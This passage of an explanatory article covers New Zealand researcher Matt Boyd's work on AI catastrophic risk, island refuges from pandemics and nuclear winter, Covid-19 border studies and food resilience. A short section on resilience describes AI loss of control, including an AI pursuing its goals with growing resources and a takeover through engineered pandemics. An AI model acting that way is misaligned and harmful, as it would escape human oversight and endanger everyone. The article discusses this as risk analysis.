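# Matt Boyd on AI, catastrophic risk and New Zealand's national resilience

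## Matt Boyd and his warnings about artificial intelligence

Matt Boyd is a New Zealand researcher who studies global catastrophes and how a small island country can prepare for them. He has a PhD in philosophy and founded Adapt Research, the company through which he publishes on health, technology and catastrophic risk. His usual co-author is Nick Wilson, a professor of public health at the University of Otago, Wellington. Since 2017 the two have written about artificial intelligence (AI), about islands as places where society might survive a disaster, and about how New Zealand would cope if trade stopped.

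Boyd also runs a charity, Islands for the Future of Humanity. The Charities Register lists him as executive director from October 2024 and shows an income of $2,000 for the year to March 2025. The charity says on its Givealittle page that it aims to help communities become resilient to major risks. In 2019 he did paid research and writing for the AI Forum of New Zealand's publications. The forum works on AI policy and skills, with support from the government's business ministry.

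A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm to human wellbeing worldwide. An existential risk is worse because it threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of any chance of a flourishing civilisation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system at least as capable as humans at most intellectual tasks. Boyd thinks AI could cause a catastrophe before AGI exists, and much of his writing concerns people misusing or losing track of less capable systems.

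### The papers of 2017 and 2020

Boyd and Wilson (2017) addressed New Zealand officials in *Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper in the journal Policy Quarterly. They complained that government documents on AI were "strikingly upbeat" and named few dangers. They argued that vague warnings are easy to ignore, so they described four risks in some detail.

The risk of bias and injustice already existed in New Zealand, where officials use a large linked database, the Integrated Data Infrastructure, to predict which groups will need social assistance. A system that learns from human records can pick up human prejudice, and the people using it may be unable to inspect its rules. Boyd and Wilson also asked whether anyone would keep a human in charge of such decisions once the system had proved more reliable.

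They worried that AI would come to dominate public discourse in the media. They cited an estimate from the security company Trend Micro that $200,000 buys enough fake news and fake social media to bring real protesters into the street over an invented issue. AI could do this more efficiently and tailor the message to each reader. Their concerns about economic chaos were mass unemployment, widening inequality and a workforce that might lack the skills for any new jobs.

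Last, they covered security and existential risk, listing cyber-attacks, autonomous weapons that are hard to switch off, and several ways AI might threaten everyone. Someone could program a system to do something devastating, or a system could pursue a benevolent goal by destructive means. A system could also blunder, for instance by devising a pathogen without knowing that it infects humans. They kept this part short and said they were avoiding "theological speculation" about AI, although they thought it more likely than not that systems would be more capable than humans at most tasks within 20 to 30 years.

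Boyd and Wilson then compared New Zealand's response to AI with those of other governments. The United States had issued 23 recommendations, including ethical training for AI practitioners and the monitoring of milestones in AI development. Canada had committed $125 million to a national strategy, though mainly to attract talent and lead the field. The European Union was moving towards rules for robots, and its new data protection law let people ask for an explanation of an automated decision. Britain had ethical guidance for data use in the public sector, but it did not cover private companies. Boyd and Wilson did not think any of these governments had dealt properly with profound social change, let alone existential risk. In their view, New Zealand had hardly any governmental response, and its business ministry wanted to promote the country as a test bed for new technologies.

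They proposed five actions:

- fund research on the risks and effects of AI, including the ethical and psychological ones
- inform the public and involve it in decisions
- produce clear policy recommendations covering each kind of risk
- support a single global body on AI similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or else a "club" of countries of the kind the economist William Nordhaus had suggested for climate policy
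- maintain a vision of New Zealand as an equal and free society with a right to truthful information

Most of this is a programme of research and discussion. It contains no draft rule for AI companies, and the authors said explicitly that the article was not the place for normative conclusions. Boyd was making a similar case in person. On the Adapt Research blog, he recalls speaking to philosophers in Dunedin in December 2017 about AI as a threat to democracy and free will.

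Two years later, officials had started on some of the original list. Statistics New Zealand had reviewed how government agencies use algorithms and drafted a charter for them, the Productivity Commission was studying automation and jobs, and New Zealand had initiated the Christchurch Call, an international effort against harmful online content. In *Catastrophic Risk from Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) therefore left the everyday policy questions to others and narrowed their focus to six risks that still seemed to lack an adequate response: the erosion of democracy, totalitarianism, violence and conflict, AI in combination with other threats, AGI, and risks nobody had yet thought of.

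The authors described how some of these risks could arise. To illustrate conflict, they recalled that trading algorithms had wiped 9% off the Dow Jones index within half an hour in 2010, and asked what the equivalent would look like with a swarm of armed drones. As an example of risks combining, they pointed out that AI which reliably located submarines could tempt a nuclear power to strike first, because submarines carry the weapons meant for retaliation. Machine learning might also help a handful of scientists make a dangerous organism, on purpose or by accident. Later in the paper, they concede that guarding against such threats might itself require some intrusive surveillance, which is in tension with their section on totalitarianism. They call this ironic but do not resolve it.

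The main proposal was a dedicated government unit. It could sit in the prime minister's department, the foreign ministry or the business ministry, with some independence and a staff of engineers, biotechnology experts, historians and ethicists. It would read the international research, estimate the probability and size of each risk, run table-top exercises and advise ministers. Boyd and Wilson suggested spending perhaps 0.01% of GDP, about $25 million in the first year, on analysing AI and other catastrophic risks, and compared this to an insurance premium. They chose the figure because it seemed reasonable and did not derive it from an estimate of how much risk the unit would remove.

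They also gave examples of rules the unit might consider, such as certifying developers and banning AI that impersonates humans. As for the global body, France and Canada had by then started an international panel on AI, modelled on the climate panel, and New Zealand had expressed interest in joining. Nothing links that panel to the 2017 article, and Boyd and Wilson had credited the idea of global AI governance to earlier academics. The 2020 paper discloses Boyd's AI Forum funding and also praises a 2019 AI Forum report as the most comprehensive on AI in New Zealand.

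A 2020 paper co-written by Boyd said that concerns about AGI "are not particularly pressing now", a judgement that has aged badly. It cited a survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom that put the chance of human-level AI at 50% by 2040, and called on policymakers to at least agree on when to start thinking about it and which signals should make them start sooner. The advances it raised concerns about were a program that played strategy games, another that predicted the shapes of proteins, a text generator, and fake video, each of which did one kind of job. The leading systems of late 2026 are general-purpose, and a single model can write, reason, program and operate other software for its user.

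A much earlier forecast was also available in 2020 from Shane Legg, a New Zealander who grew up in Rotorua and co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Since 2009, Legg has given even odds of AGI by 2028. Hartwich (2026) reports in *New Zealand ignores the Kiwi who saw the future coming* that Legg recently confirmed that forecast. Legg may be wrong, but a government working to his date would have had about eight years from the time of the paper, rather than the twenty suggested by the survey. The request for warning signals now looks better than the reassurance that came with it.

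### What Boyd has asked for since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI risk became front-page news the following year, but Boyd's work mostly moved away from the subject. From late 2023 onwards, the Adapt Research blog deals largely with fuel, food, shipping, minerals and electricity. One post is partly about AI and summarises an assessment, ordered by the US Congress, of six global threats. In 2023 Boyd also discussed AI, among other topics, with the journalist Peter Griffin of BusinessDesk, a business news service. Very little of this work is about regulating AI as such.

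Before the 2023 election, Boyd and other researchers asked the five parties in Parliament whether they would favour a law like the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The question mentioned "out-of-control artificial intelligence", but Wilson, Broadbent and colleagues (2023) reported that August, in *Where do the parties stand?*, that no party expressed any concern about such AI. Only Te Pāti Māori said it would consider such a law. National had no plans for one, and ACT said it "currently has no views" on nuclear war or out-of-control AI, an answer the researchers called refreshingly transparent. The parties gave brief written answers to a broad question, so their silence on AI is better evidence that it was a low priority than that they had a considered position on it.

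Boyd's clearest requests about AI in these years date from August 2025. The government had published a draft briefing on long-term hazards, and Wilson, Kerr and Boyd (2025) objected in *New government document on hazards* that it barely touched on AI's dangers. They wanted New Zealand to work with like-minded countries on international treaties for AI governance, and to strengthen its defences against cyber-attack and AI-generated misinformation. They also asked for upgraded biological weapons rules and the capacity to close the border quickly, since AI may make engineered pandemics more likely. Their short piece does not set out what a treaty should contain.

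AI has a small part in *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, a longer paper from that November (Boyd and Wilson, 2025). Boyd and Wilson named failures of advanced AI among the global catastrophic risks that New Zealand's risk assessments miss. They also gave AI one row in a table of 14 slow-moving global stresses, using a list from the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre. The possible effects on New Zealand listed for the "propagation" of AI are sudden failures across connected systems such as electricity, communications and finance, the loss of human decision-making capacity, and irreversible social change such as totalitarian surveillance. The countermeasures listed are safety research, AI governance frameworks, human oversight of critical systems with "kill switches", more domestic technological capability, and modular systems that do not all fail at once. Boyd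 and Wilson describe the table as illustrative. The abstract lists nuclear conflict, volcanic eruptions and engineered pandemics, but not AI, as global hazards that New Zealand should add to its planning.

The public would probably accept some planning. *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks*, by Kerr, Boyd and Wilson, reports a survey of more than 1,000 New Zealanders in which 66% wanted specific government plans for catastrophes such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics. This doesn't show that they support any particular rule on AI.

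### Resilience as a hedge against AI

Boyd's most distinctive opinions about AI appear in his comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people debate how to do the most good. Several concern the Munk Debate of June 2023, a public event in Toronto about whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. The debate frustrated Boyd, who called it "an unhelpful mess". He thought Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, who argued that AI does pose an existential threat, never told the audience step by step how a disaster would happen. He was harsher about Melanie Mitchell, who argued the other side and seemed to him either uninformed about the main arguments or unwilling to engage with them.

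Boyd wrote that talk of extinction puts too many people off, while a focus on bias and injustice ignores the worst outcomes. He proposed a middle ground, in which advocates describe one, three or ten ways AI development could lead to a catastrophe that kills 1% of people, because governments already care about disasters of that size. He urged Forum readers who thought AI the most pressing issue to write up their best solution for a United Nations consultation, which he saw as a chance to put AI alongside biological and nuclear weapons in global governance. He is not enthusiastic about predictions of imminent superintelligence. When the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published a set of essays forecasting it, Boyd thought they read like marketing and pointed out that Aschenbrenner had just founded an AGI investment firm.

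In another comment, Boyd connected AI to the rest of his work, writing that "many (most?)" of the pathways from AI to extinction run through other catastrophes: a pandemic, nuclear war, a war between great powers, or the failure of global infrastructure or food production. He would therefore like "quite a bit more hedging", meaning money and attention for surviving those catastrophes in case efforts to make AI safe fail. He did not estimate what share of the pathways run through other catastrophes.

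How well resilience hedges against an AI disaster depends on the type of disaster. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

National resilience helps most against nuclear war. If a hacked or malfunctioning AI system helps to start a nuclear war in the Northern Hemisphere, New Zealand faces lost trade and a colder climate, just as it would if a human had started it. Stored fuel and a plan for growing food would help in either case. Resilience is also a reasonable hedge against an engineered pathogen, provided that someone detects the outbreak abroad and New Zealand closes its border in time. Cyber-attack is harder to guard against because distance is no protection on a network, but a country that can run farms and payments without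 its usual systems will recover faster.

Diesel reserves do not protect an election from manipulation, and closing the border does not prevent surveillance at home. These resilience measures therefore offer almost no protection against two of the six risks from the 2020 paper, the erosion of democracy and totalitarianism.

Loss of control over AI could take two forms. An AI system might cause one terrible accident and then stop, in which case survivors on an island could rebuild. Or it might keep pursuing its goals with growing resources, and the survivors would face an opponent with time to reach them. The August 2025 briefing that Boyd co-wrote raises the possibility of an AI takeover through several engineered pandemics at once. Closing the border might hold off the diseases for a while, but it would not stop the system that released them, and a capable system could try another route.

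This is why people who put AI first tend to be unpersuaded by the case for refuges. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, is the best-known example. The New Zealand Listener summarises his argument as saying that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence, it will destroy the human race. If he is right, people in even a well-stocked New Zealand would die too, though perhaps later, and all the effort should go into making sure nobody builds it.

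Boyd's case requires a decent share of AI disasters to be temporary, which is possible even if Yudkowsky is right about others. New Zealand also has little influence over foreign AI companies but much more control over its own fuel tanks, which would be useful after a volcanic eruption too. The same 2025 paper on pathways describes risk management downstream of the most advanced models as relatively immature, which fits his complaint that too little effort goes into what happens if prevention fails. But his argument depends heavily on the word "most", and he has offered no evidence for it. Hedging looks sound as an addition to work on AI itself but weak as a replacement for it, though Boyd asked only for "more hedging".

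### New Zealand's light-touch policy

Governments since 2023 have mainly treated AI as an economic opportunity. But the Office of the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor warned in 2023 that New Zealand must move to regulate AI, according to Research Professional News' *This week* column. Cabinet announced a strategic direction on AI in June 2024, according to KPMG's *Addressing the AI gaps to foster trust in government* (2026). The first national strategy followed in July 2025.

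*New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), is subtitled "Investing with Confidence". Officials wrote it with the help of AI, and the minister, Shane Reti, offered this as proof that the government would "walk the talk". The ministry calls its approach "light-touch and principles-based" and describes New Zealand as a "sophisticated adopter" of tools that others build. The country still had no AI-specific law in October 2026.

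There is a reasonable case for this. New Zealand's productivity has long been weak, and the IMF's *AI and New Zealand's Productivity Challenge* (2026) finds that AI could help, though the size of the gain is uncertain. A country that adopts AI models but does not build them has few developers to regulate, and strict local rules might only delay useful tools. Boyd and Wilson conceded part of the point in 2017, when they wrote that regulating within borders "will not prevent abuse across borders".

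Critics reply that those who adopt AI also face problems. In *New AI strategy is long on ‘economic opportunity’* (2025), Andrew Lensen, who teaches AI at Victoria University of Wellington, placed New Zealand among "the most relaxed nations" on AI regulation. He prefers the European Union's tiers, which ban a few uses such as social scoring, put strict duties on high-risk ones such as hiring, and leave most of the rest alone. He argues that such rules would do little to reduce productivity unless a company was doing something risky. Among New Zealanders, 66% are nervous about AI, and experts have called for regulation in an open letter.

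The IMF's own figures partly support the critics, with about a third of all workers in jobs at risk of displacement. The state has also become a large adopter of AI. In 2026 the government said it would cut 8,700 public service jobs by 2029, with AI taking over some of the work. The law professor Alexandra Andhov objected that ministers were doing this without safeguards. In *Deploying AI could cost more than employing people* (2026), she also questions the savings.

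Boyd is arguing about something slightly different from either camp. A treaty, a protected power grid and a unit that studies catastrophic risk would place hardly any burden on a business that wants to use a chatbot, so a light-touch government could adopt all three. European-style tiers would do little about a pandemic that began with AI misuse in another country.

AI became an election issue in 2026. In July, after Australia unveiled a national AI agency, debate revived over whether New Zealand should have its own AI office (Tukaki, *Calls Grow for New Zealand to Establish a National Office of AI*, 2026). Labour promised one in September. Its plan, *Making AI work for NZ* (New Zealand Labour Party, 2026), includes a senior minister accountable for the office's work, standards for decisions that affect people's lives, and payment for creators. RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator,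 copyright rules if elected* (2026) also lists an online safety regulator. The Greens pledged to regulate AI too (Otago Daily Times, *'We don't work for AI'*, 2026). Six parties had published AI commitments by the time advance voting opened on 26 October. According to News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026), they agreed only that new data centres should supply their own electricity. They disagreed on whether the country needs an AI office or regulator.

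Labour's office looks a little like the unit that Boyd and Wilson proposed in 2020, but no source links it to them, and its job would be different. Labour's statement covers work, accountability, creators and power bills, but does not mention engineered pandemics, nuclear weapons or loss of control.

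## Which islands could survive a pandemic or a nuclear winter

An island refuge is an island nation whose society could survive a global catastrophe and help rebuild elsewhere. Boyd and Wilson have compared possible refuges in three papers, two on pandemics and one on nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities may cause after a nuclear war. Besides surviving, the islanders would have to help restart industry in places that had lost it, so Boyd and Wilson also look for a population with a wide range of skills, its own energy supply and a government that still works.

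The idea is older than their work. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, considered shelters underground and in space, where feeding people and disposing of waste are serious problems. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, thought islands could protect people from many biological risks but warned that tsunamis and diseases spread by birds could still reach them.

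Boyd and Wilson's work on refuges grew out of research on border closure. In *Can pandemic threats justify border closure for island nations like NZ?*, Wilson, Boyd and colleagues (2017) weighed the costs and benefits of completely closing New Zealand's border. They found that closing it quickly would benefit the country overall in some very severe pandemics, even after accounting for lost tourism and trade.

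### The pandemic rankings

In *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* (2020), Boyd and Wilson ranked 20 countries. The paper appeared online in September 2019, shortly before Covid-19, but they had in mind a much worse threat, either an engineered pathogen that could kill everyone it reached or several released at once.

To qualify, a country had to be a sovereign state recognised by the United Nations, with more than 250,000 people and no land border or bridge to another country. People on a smaller island might well survive, but the authors doubted that such an island would have enough technical experts to rebuild an industrial society.

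Boyd and Wilson used published data to describe each country in nine domains covering its location, population, resources and society. The overall score was an average between 0 and 1. ScienceAlert lists the top scorers as Australia (0.71), New Zealand (0.68) and Iceland (0.64), with every other country below 0.50. Australia came first because it produces far more food and energy than it needs, according to a University of Otago press release. Japan and Malta scored much lower despite being fairly rich. Several other islands lacked their own energy supplies, or the political stability needed to cooperate after a disaster.

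An average is an awkward way to choose a refuge because strength in one area can hide a fatal weakness in another. Suppose two countries are scored only on food and political stability. One gets 1 for food and 0 for stability, and the other gets 0.5 for both. Their averages are equal, but the country with no stability looks like a much worse refuge.

The paper left open how much weight each domain should carry. Different weights could easily put New Zealand ahead of Australia, since their scores differ by only 0.03. Iceland, in third place, leads the next country by more than 0.14, so the makeup of the top three looks more certain than their order. The ranking also left out how quickly each government could close its border, which might be decisive in a fast-moving pandemic. It treated each country as a single unit, although Tasmania or New Zealand's South Island might make a better refuge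 than the whole country.

Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Optimizing Island Refuges against Global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, considered five more factors and built a new score from 14 global indices. Australia again scored 0.71, while New Zealand scored 0.64 and Iceland 0.58. The indicators had changed, so the lower scores for New Zealand and Iceland don't mean that either had become less suitable. It is mildly reassuring that the same three countries led again, but Boyd and Wilson chose both sets of indicators, and rich, well-governed countries tend to do well on most international indices.

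Neither ranking established whether islanders want their countries to serve as refuges. Five of the 20 countries are in the Caribbean, and Global Voices' *Is the Caribbean apocalypse-proof?* (2020) collected reactions there. Most people were amused. Some enjoyed the irony of the Global North scrambling to the Global South for safety, and one response was "We need to protect our shitholes." The Bahamas, the highest-ranked Caribbean country, was still recovering from Hurricane Dorian. Australia was dealing with bushfires and, according to the article, was unlikely to welcome outsiders anyway, given its record on migration.

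A few comments on social media are poor evidence of public opinion, and Boyd and Wilson listed islanders' views as a subject for further research. Those views matter because a refuge may have to turn away people who will die outside, including some of its residents' relatives, and the residents would then be expected to help everyone else recover.

### How islands did in Covid-19

North & South's *The Scholar of Doom* said that Boyd's papers on border closure had seemed exotic until Covid-19. The pandemic let him and his colleagues check whether islands could keep a disease out.

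*Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared 193 jurisdictions, 48 of them islands. It used excess mortality, the number of deaths above what earlier trends would predict, adjusted for the age of each population. This measure doesn't rely on official Covid-19 death counts, which miss many deaths in countries with little testing.

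They singled out Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan as having an explicit exclusion/elimination strategy, which means keeping a disease out at the border or stamping out its spread instead of slowing it. They also recorded how long each government kept its border at the strictest level on an Oxford University index, which means a ban on arrivals from all regions or total closure. Citizens could sometimes still come home through quarantine.

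| Group | Jurisdictions | Mean excess deaths per 100,000, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit exclusion/elimination strategy | 5 | −2.1 |
| All others | 188 | 166.5 |
| Islands | 48 | 64.8 |
| Non-islands | 145 | 194.3 |
| Islands that never reached the strictest border level | 9 | 27.5 |
| Islands at that level for less than the median time | 20 | 102.8 |
| Islands at that level for more than the median time | 19 | 42.3 |

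The five elimination jurisdictions did extremely well, and islands had about a third of the excess mortality of other places. Among the 39 islands that reached the strictest level, those that stayed there longer had fewer excess deaths (a correlation of −0.62). The relationship was not significant among non-islands.

The table also shows that the islands that never fully closed did best of all, which is awkward for the authors. Iceland, Barbados, and Antigua and Barbuda were among them, and all three had fewer deaths than expected over the two years. These islands still used quarantine, but their success suggests that total closure was only one way to protect an island from Covid-19.

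Closing early did not predict fewer deaths either. But the authors counted the days from 1 January 2020, which is a poor measure of how fast a government reacted to its own first case. New Zealand and Taiwan reached the strictest level at about the same time, but New Zealand did so 20 days after its first detected case and Taiwan did so 58 days after.

Among the 19 islands with corruption data, the length of closure no longer had a statistically significant effect after Boyd and colleagues controlled for corruption and income. This may be because competent governments both run good quarantine systems and do many other things that save lives, but the sample may also be too small to detect a real effect.

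Six countries in Oceania with especially long closures each have an estimated excess mortality of exactly zero. Actual death counts in six small countries would almost never come out that way, so the zeros probably come from the model behind the estimates. They may well be close to the truth, but they are weak evidence for a relationship between closure and deaths.

Boyd and colleagues found no consistent link between border restrictions and economic growth, and concluded that strict restrictions may not significantly harm economies. But harm is hard to see in their measure because they calculated growth from five-year averages of GDP per person, so a 5% fall in 2020 would lower the result by only about one percentage point. Even on this measure, among the richest third of countries, those with long closures had lower growth in 2019–20 than those with short ones (−0.9% against 1.2%). In Oceania,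 countries with long closures grew faster. It is safest to conclude that the data do not show the economic cost of closing borders.

Comparisons between countries cannot prove that border policy caused the difference in deaths, because nobody assigned the policies at random and the study did not adjust for trust in government, chronic illness or vaccination. Virus genomes from New Zealand give more direct evidence about the mechanism. They show several separate introductions before the border controls of 2020 and a high rate of new introductions after quarantine ended in 2022. By then most people had been able to get vaccinated. New Zealand's cumulative excess mortality stayed below zero until April 2023, more than a year after it eased its strictest border controls.

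The other 2025 study, in BMJ Open, examined whether better-prepared jurisdictions had fewer excess deaths. It covered 194 jurisdictions and used the Global Health Security Index, which rates how well countries can prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. Boyd, Baker and Wilson report in *The Global Health Security Index* that islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 193 for non-islands. Among non-islands, higher scores predicted fewer excess deaths, even after controlling for income and corruption. A non-island country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 could expect about 27 fewer if its score were 10 points higher. The score was not a useful predictor of excess deaths on islands. The economic models again fitted poorly.

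The authors think geography and border control mattered more on islands than the capacities the index measures. In *Flawed data, and hasty Covid-19 conclusions got preparedness wrong* (2026), Boyd adds that more democratic islands did better, perhaps because closing a border and ending local outbreaks require public consent. This finding is also an association, and his explanation is a guess.

Both studies define islands more loosely than the 2019 ranking did. The 193-jurisdiction study includes Haiti and Papua New Guinea, which have land borders, and Singapore, which has links to the mainland. The averages therefore describe islands in general more than the few that might serve as refuges. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) looked at the ten best-rated islands from the 2021 paper. By January 2022 the estimated Covid-19 death toll per 100,000 was low in the ranking's leaders, at about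 1 in New Zealand, 11 in Australia and 18 in Iceland. In Trinidad and Tobago, also in the top ten, it was 340, higher than the 299 in the United States.

Baum and Adams also questioned the focus on island nations. China kept the virus largely under control for two years despite having 14 neighbours, the world's longest land border and the first outbreak. The state of Western Australia had 49 official cases per 100,000 in January 2022, compared with about 8,000 in New South Wales. Both China and Western Australia kept trading, and Western Australia continued to export iron ore, so a refuge could support people elsewhere during a pandemic.

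Boyd complains on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who live on continents underplay what islands can contribute. Water makes a border easier to control, although China and Western Australia show that a determined government can sometimes control one without it.

It is less clear that any of them could have kept out a worse disease. The Omicron variant was already spreading in Western Australia when the state opened its border in March 2022, and a lockdown in Shanghai that spring caused food shortages. Baum and Adams thought a virus that infectious might get into any refuge that still had contact with the outside world. A deadlier disease would give people more reason to keep the border shut, but it could also kill or disable the staff who run quarantine. Covid-19 never stopped world trade, so it didn't test whether an island could manage alone.

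### Which islands could eat in a nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is one kind of abrupt sunlight reduction scenario, a sudden fall in the sunlight reaching the ground. A large volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact could also cause one. In their 2022 paper in Risk Analysis, Boyd and Wilson assessed food first and failed any country that could not feed itself, however well it did on everything else. This avoids the main weakness of averaging, at least for food, because high scores on other measures cannot make up for a failure to feed the population.

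Boyd and Nick Wilson started with estimates of how much food 38 island nations produced, in kilocalories per resident per day. They reduced each estimate by the percentages that Xia and colleagues had calculated with climate and crop models for 5, 27 and 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere. They then checked which countries would still produce at least 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, roughly what people need to avoid losing weight. With 150 million tonnes of soot, only Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu would.

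According to the preprint, New Zealand produced about 9,600 kilocalories of food per resident per day, much of it for export. A severe nuclear winter would cut that by about 58%, to 4,000, which is 1.8 times the threshold and enough for everyone in the country and another four million people. These figures are approximate because Boyd and Wilson changed some of the preprint's numbers before publication, although the main conclusions stayed the same.

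The five countries passed for different reasons. In the preprint's figures, Iceland would lose about 70% of its food production, but it starts with more than five times what its people need. Australia also has a very large surplus and would lose only about a quarter of its production. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands produce much less per person, but the models predict losses of only around 4% and 13%. Indonesia starts with more food per person than either of them but would still fall below the threshold.

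Only eight of the 38 islands passed even with 5 million tonnes of soot, which has little effect on most islands' harvests. Many of the others probably don't grow enough food in an ordinary year and depend on imports. The calculation assumes that farms still have fuel and that everyone gets a fair share of the food.

Boyd and Wilson then compared the eight islands on 13 factors they thought would help a society keep functioning: food, energy, communication, infrastructure, access to trade, manufacturing, social cohesion, social capital, political stability, defence, education, health security and population. In the preprint they ranked the islands on each factor and averaged the ranks. Australia came first with 2.1, followed by New Zealand (2.5) and Iceland (2.8). Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands finished below Indonesia and Mauritius, neither of which had passed the severe food test.

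Ranks don't show the size of the gaps between countries. Australia's huge food surplus puts it only one place above the next country, as would a tiny lead in education. Some of the measures are also doubtful. Communication is measured by the share of people who use the internet, which could be a weakness if the network fails and people no longer know how to manage without it. Health security is measured by the Global Health Security Index, which, according to the later Covid-19 study, did not predict how islands fared.

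*No Place to Hide?*, a review of how different regions might cope with global catastrophes, favours large islands such as New Zealand and Australia. Small islands are more vulnerable to tsunamis and rising seas, and their economies are often too small to be self-sufficient. These weaknesses make Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands less suitable for rebuilding industry, even if their people would have enough to eat.

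### How bad would it be?

The food results depend heavily on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, and researchers disagree about that. Some models use 5 million tonnes for a war between India and Pakistan and 150 million for an all-out war between NATO and Russia. An analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated about 30 million tonnes for a war between the United States and Russia, with a 90% range of 14 to 66 million. Boyd and Wilson acknowledge the controversy and call the crop losses they used a likely worst case.

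The amount of soot makes a large difference to countries in the north. With 150 million tonnes, the modelled loss of food production is about 99% in the United States and 98% in France, compared with 59% and 30% with 27 million tonnes. The smaller losses would still be terrible, but far more people could survive on stored food, the remaining grain and crops now fed to animals. Australia and New Zealand would have plenty of food in either case. A milder winter would make them safer but less important to humanity's survival, because other societies would be more likely to survive.

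A volcanic winter would cause similar problems without a war. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* cites an ice-core study in which about 60% of 1,850 eruptions were in the Northern Hemisphere. This slightly favours southern refuges, though New Zealand, like Iceland and Indonesia, has large volcanoes. In the comments on the Forum summary of the nuclear winter paper, Boyd concludes that the world needs at least two prepared islands, in different hemispheres.

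He also noted that an electromagnetic pulse aimed at Australia, the top-rated refuge, could harm New Zealand, which was rated second. Such a pulse is a burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and it can wreck electronics. None of the 13 factors measures how likely a country is to be attacked. Defence spending is one of them, but it counts in a country's favour, even though military bases can attract missiles.

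Hungry neighbours could be a more immediate problem. In the preprint's severe case, Australia could feed 85 million extra people, but Indonesia would be short of food for 44 million and the Philippines for 61 million. Australia's surplus would not cover both shortfalls, let alone refugees from elsewhere. Boyd and Wilson suggest that New Zealand might need drones, fighter jets, or alliances with countries such as Australia, Indonesia and the Philippines. They offer these as ideas to study, not as recommendations. An alliance with Indonesia would presumably involve sharing food, so the number of people a refuge can feed depends partly on politics.

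In their biggest correction, Boyd and Wilson admitted that their own pandemic papers may not have paid enough attention to trade. A country with more than enough food can still run out of refined fuel or a part that nobody there can make. One failure could then cause others, until New Zealanders were living much as people did in the 18th century. Boyd and Wilson thought it was quite easy to see how this could happen, whereas the philosopher Toby Ord had written in *The Precipice* (2020) that it was hard to see why New Zealand wouldn't survive with most of its technology and institutions intact. Such a collapse could happen without any cooling, so a lower estimate of the soot would not remove the danger.

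## How New Zealand would eat and keep running without imports

New Zealand exports far more food than its people eat, but Boyd thinks they could still go hungry. Nick Wilson, Marnie Prickett and Boyd calculated that the country's main food exports contain 3.9 times as much energy as the population consumes, as RNZ (2023) reported. If a nuclear winter cut production by 8%, these exports would still contain 3.6 times the energy New Zealanders consume. The ratio would fall to 2.8 with a 28% cut and 1.5 with a 61% cut. These figures exclude food grown for the home market.

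Most of the surplus is dairy. A dairy farm needs diesel and fertiliser, a truck or train has to collect the milk every day, and a large factory has to dry it into powder. In *Risk and Resilience in the Face of Global Catastrophe*, Boyd (2023) therefore wrote that there could be excess calories, but "only if robust solutions to fuel and transport supply are found".

### What would fail first

The most detailed account of how the effects of lost trade would spread through the country is nearly 40 years old. In 1986 the government set aside $125,000 to study what a northern nuclear war would do to New Zealand, according to Papers Past's *Compensation linked to ‘nuclear winter’ study*. The money came from the compensation France had paid for bombing the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior. The ecologist Wren Green led a team of three working for the New Zealand Planning Council, a government advisory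 body. They gave more than 300 people and organisations a scenario in which nobody attacked New Zealand but all trade with the Northern Hemisphere stopped. They asked what would go wrong first, what problems people expected after six months and what preparations would help.

*Nuclear War Impacts on Distant, Non-Combatant Countries* (Green, 2024) has since updated the findings. Diesel would run out within weeks at normal rates of use. It powers farm machinery, food factories, ferries, fishing boats and the trucks that carry most goods. The main cities have only two or three days' supply of fresh vegetables, so they could run short while farmers still had animals they could no longer export. Fertiliser, pesticides, animal medicines and imported seed would run down over months and years. Machines would also break, and Wilson pointed out in a University of Otago press release that New Zealand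 cannot make many of the replacement parts for its farm and food-processing machinery.

Electricity would last longer, because dams and geothermal plants generate about three-quarters of it. The 1987 experts expected the hydro stations to run for at least two years before worn-out parts became a serious problem. An electromagnetic pulse would be far worse. They thought that after one, engineers might restore perhaps a quarter of the grid within ten days, and only 40% to 50% after a year.

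Communications have become more fragile since then. Five undersea cables carry almost all of New Zealand's international internet traffic, and most of its cloud data is stored in the United States. If the cables failed, card payments might fail too, and shops could struggle to sell the food on their shelves.

The 1987 team estimated that losing northern trade could immediately cut employment by 40–50%, and that the loss of imported insulin would kill more than 6,000 people with severe diabetes within a year. But in the team's national survey, only 4% thought loss of trade would be the most serious consequence for New Zealand, while 46% chose radioactive fallout. Scientists advising the study expected fallout to cause too few extra cancers to detect over 70 years.

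These are judgements about an event none of the experts had lived through. The insulin estimate is firmer than the one for jobs because it rests on a known group of patients and a medicine the country did not make. More than 100 public submissions followed, most of them in agreement, according to The Press' *Last say on nuke impact* (1987). Many years later, Green told the NZ Herald that nothing had come of the call to prepare.

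### Crops that can stand frost

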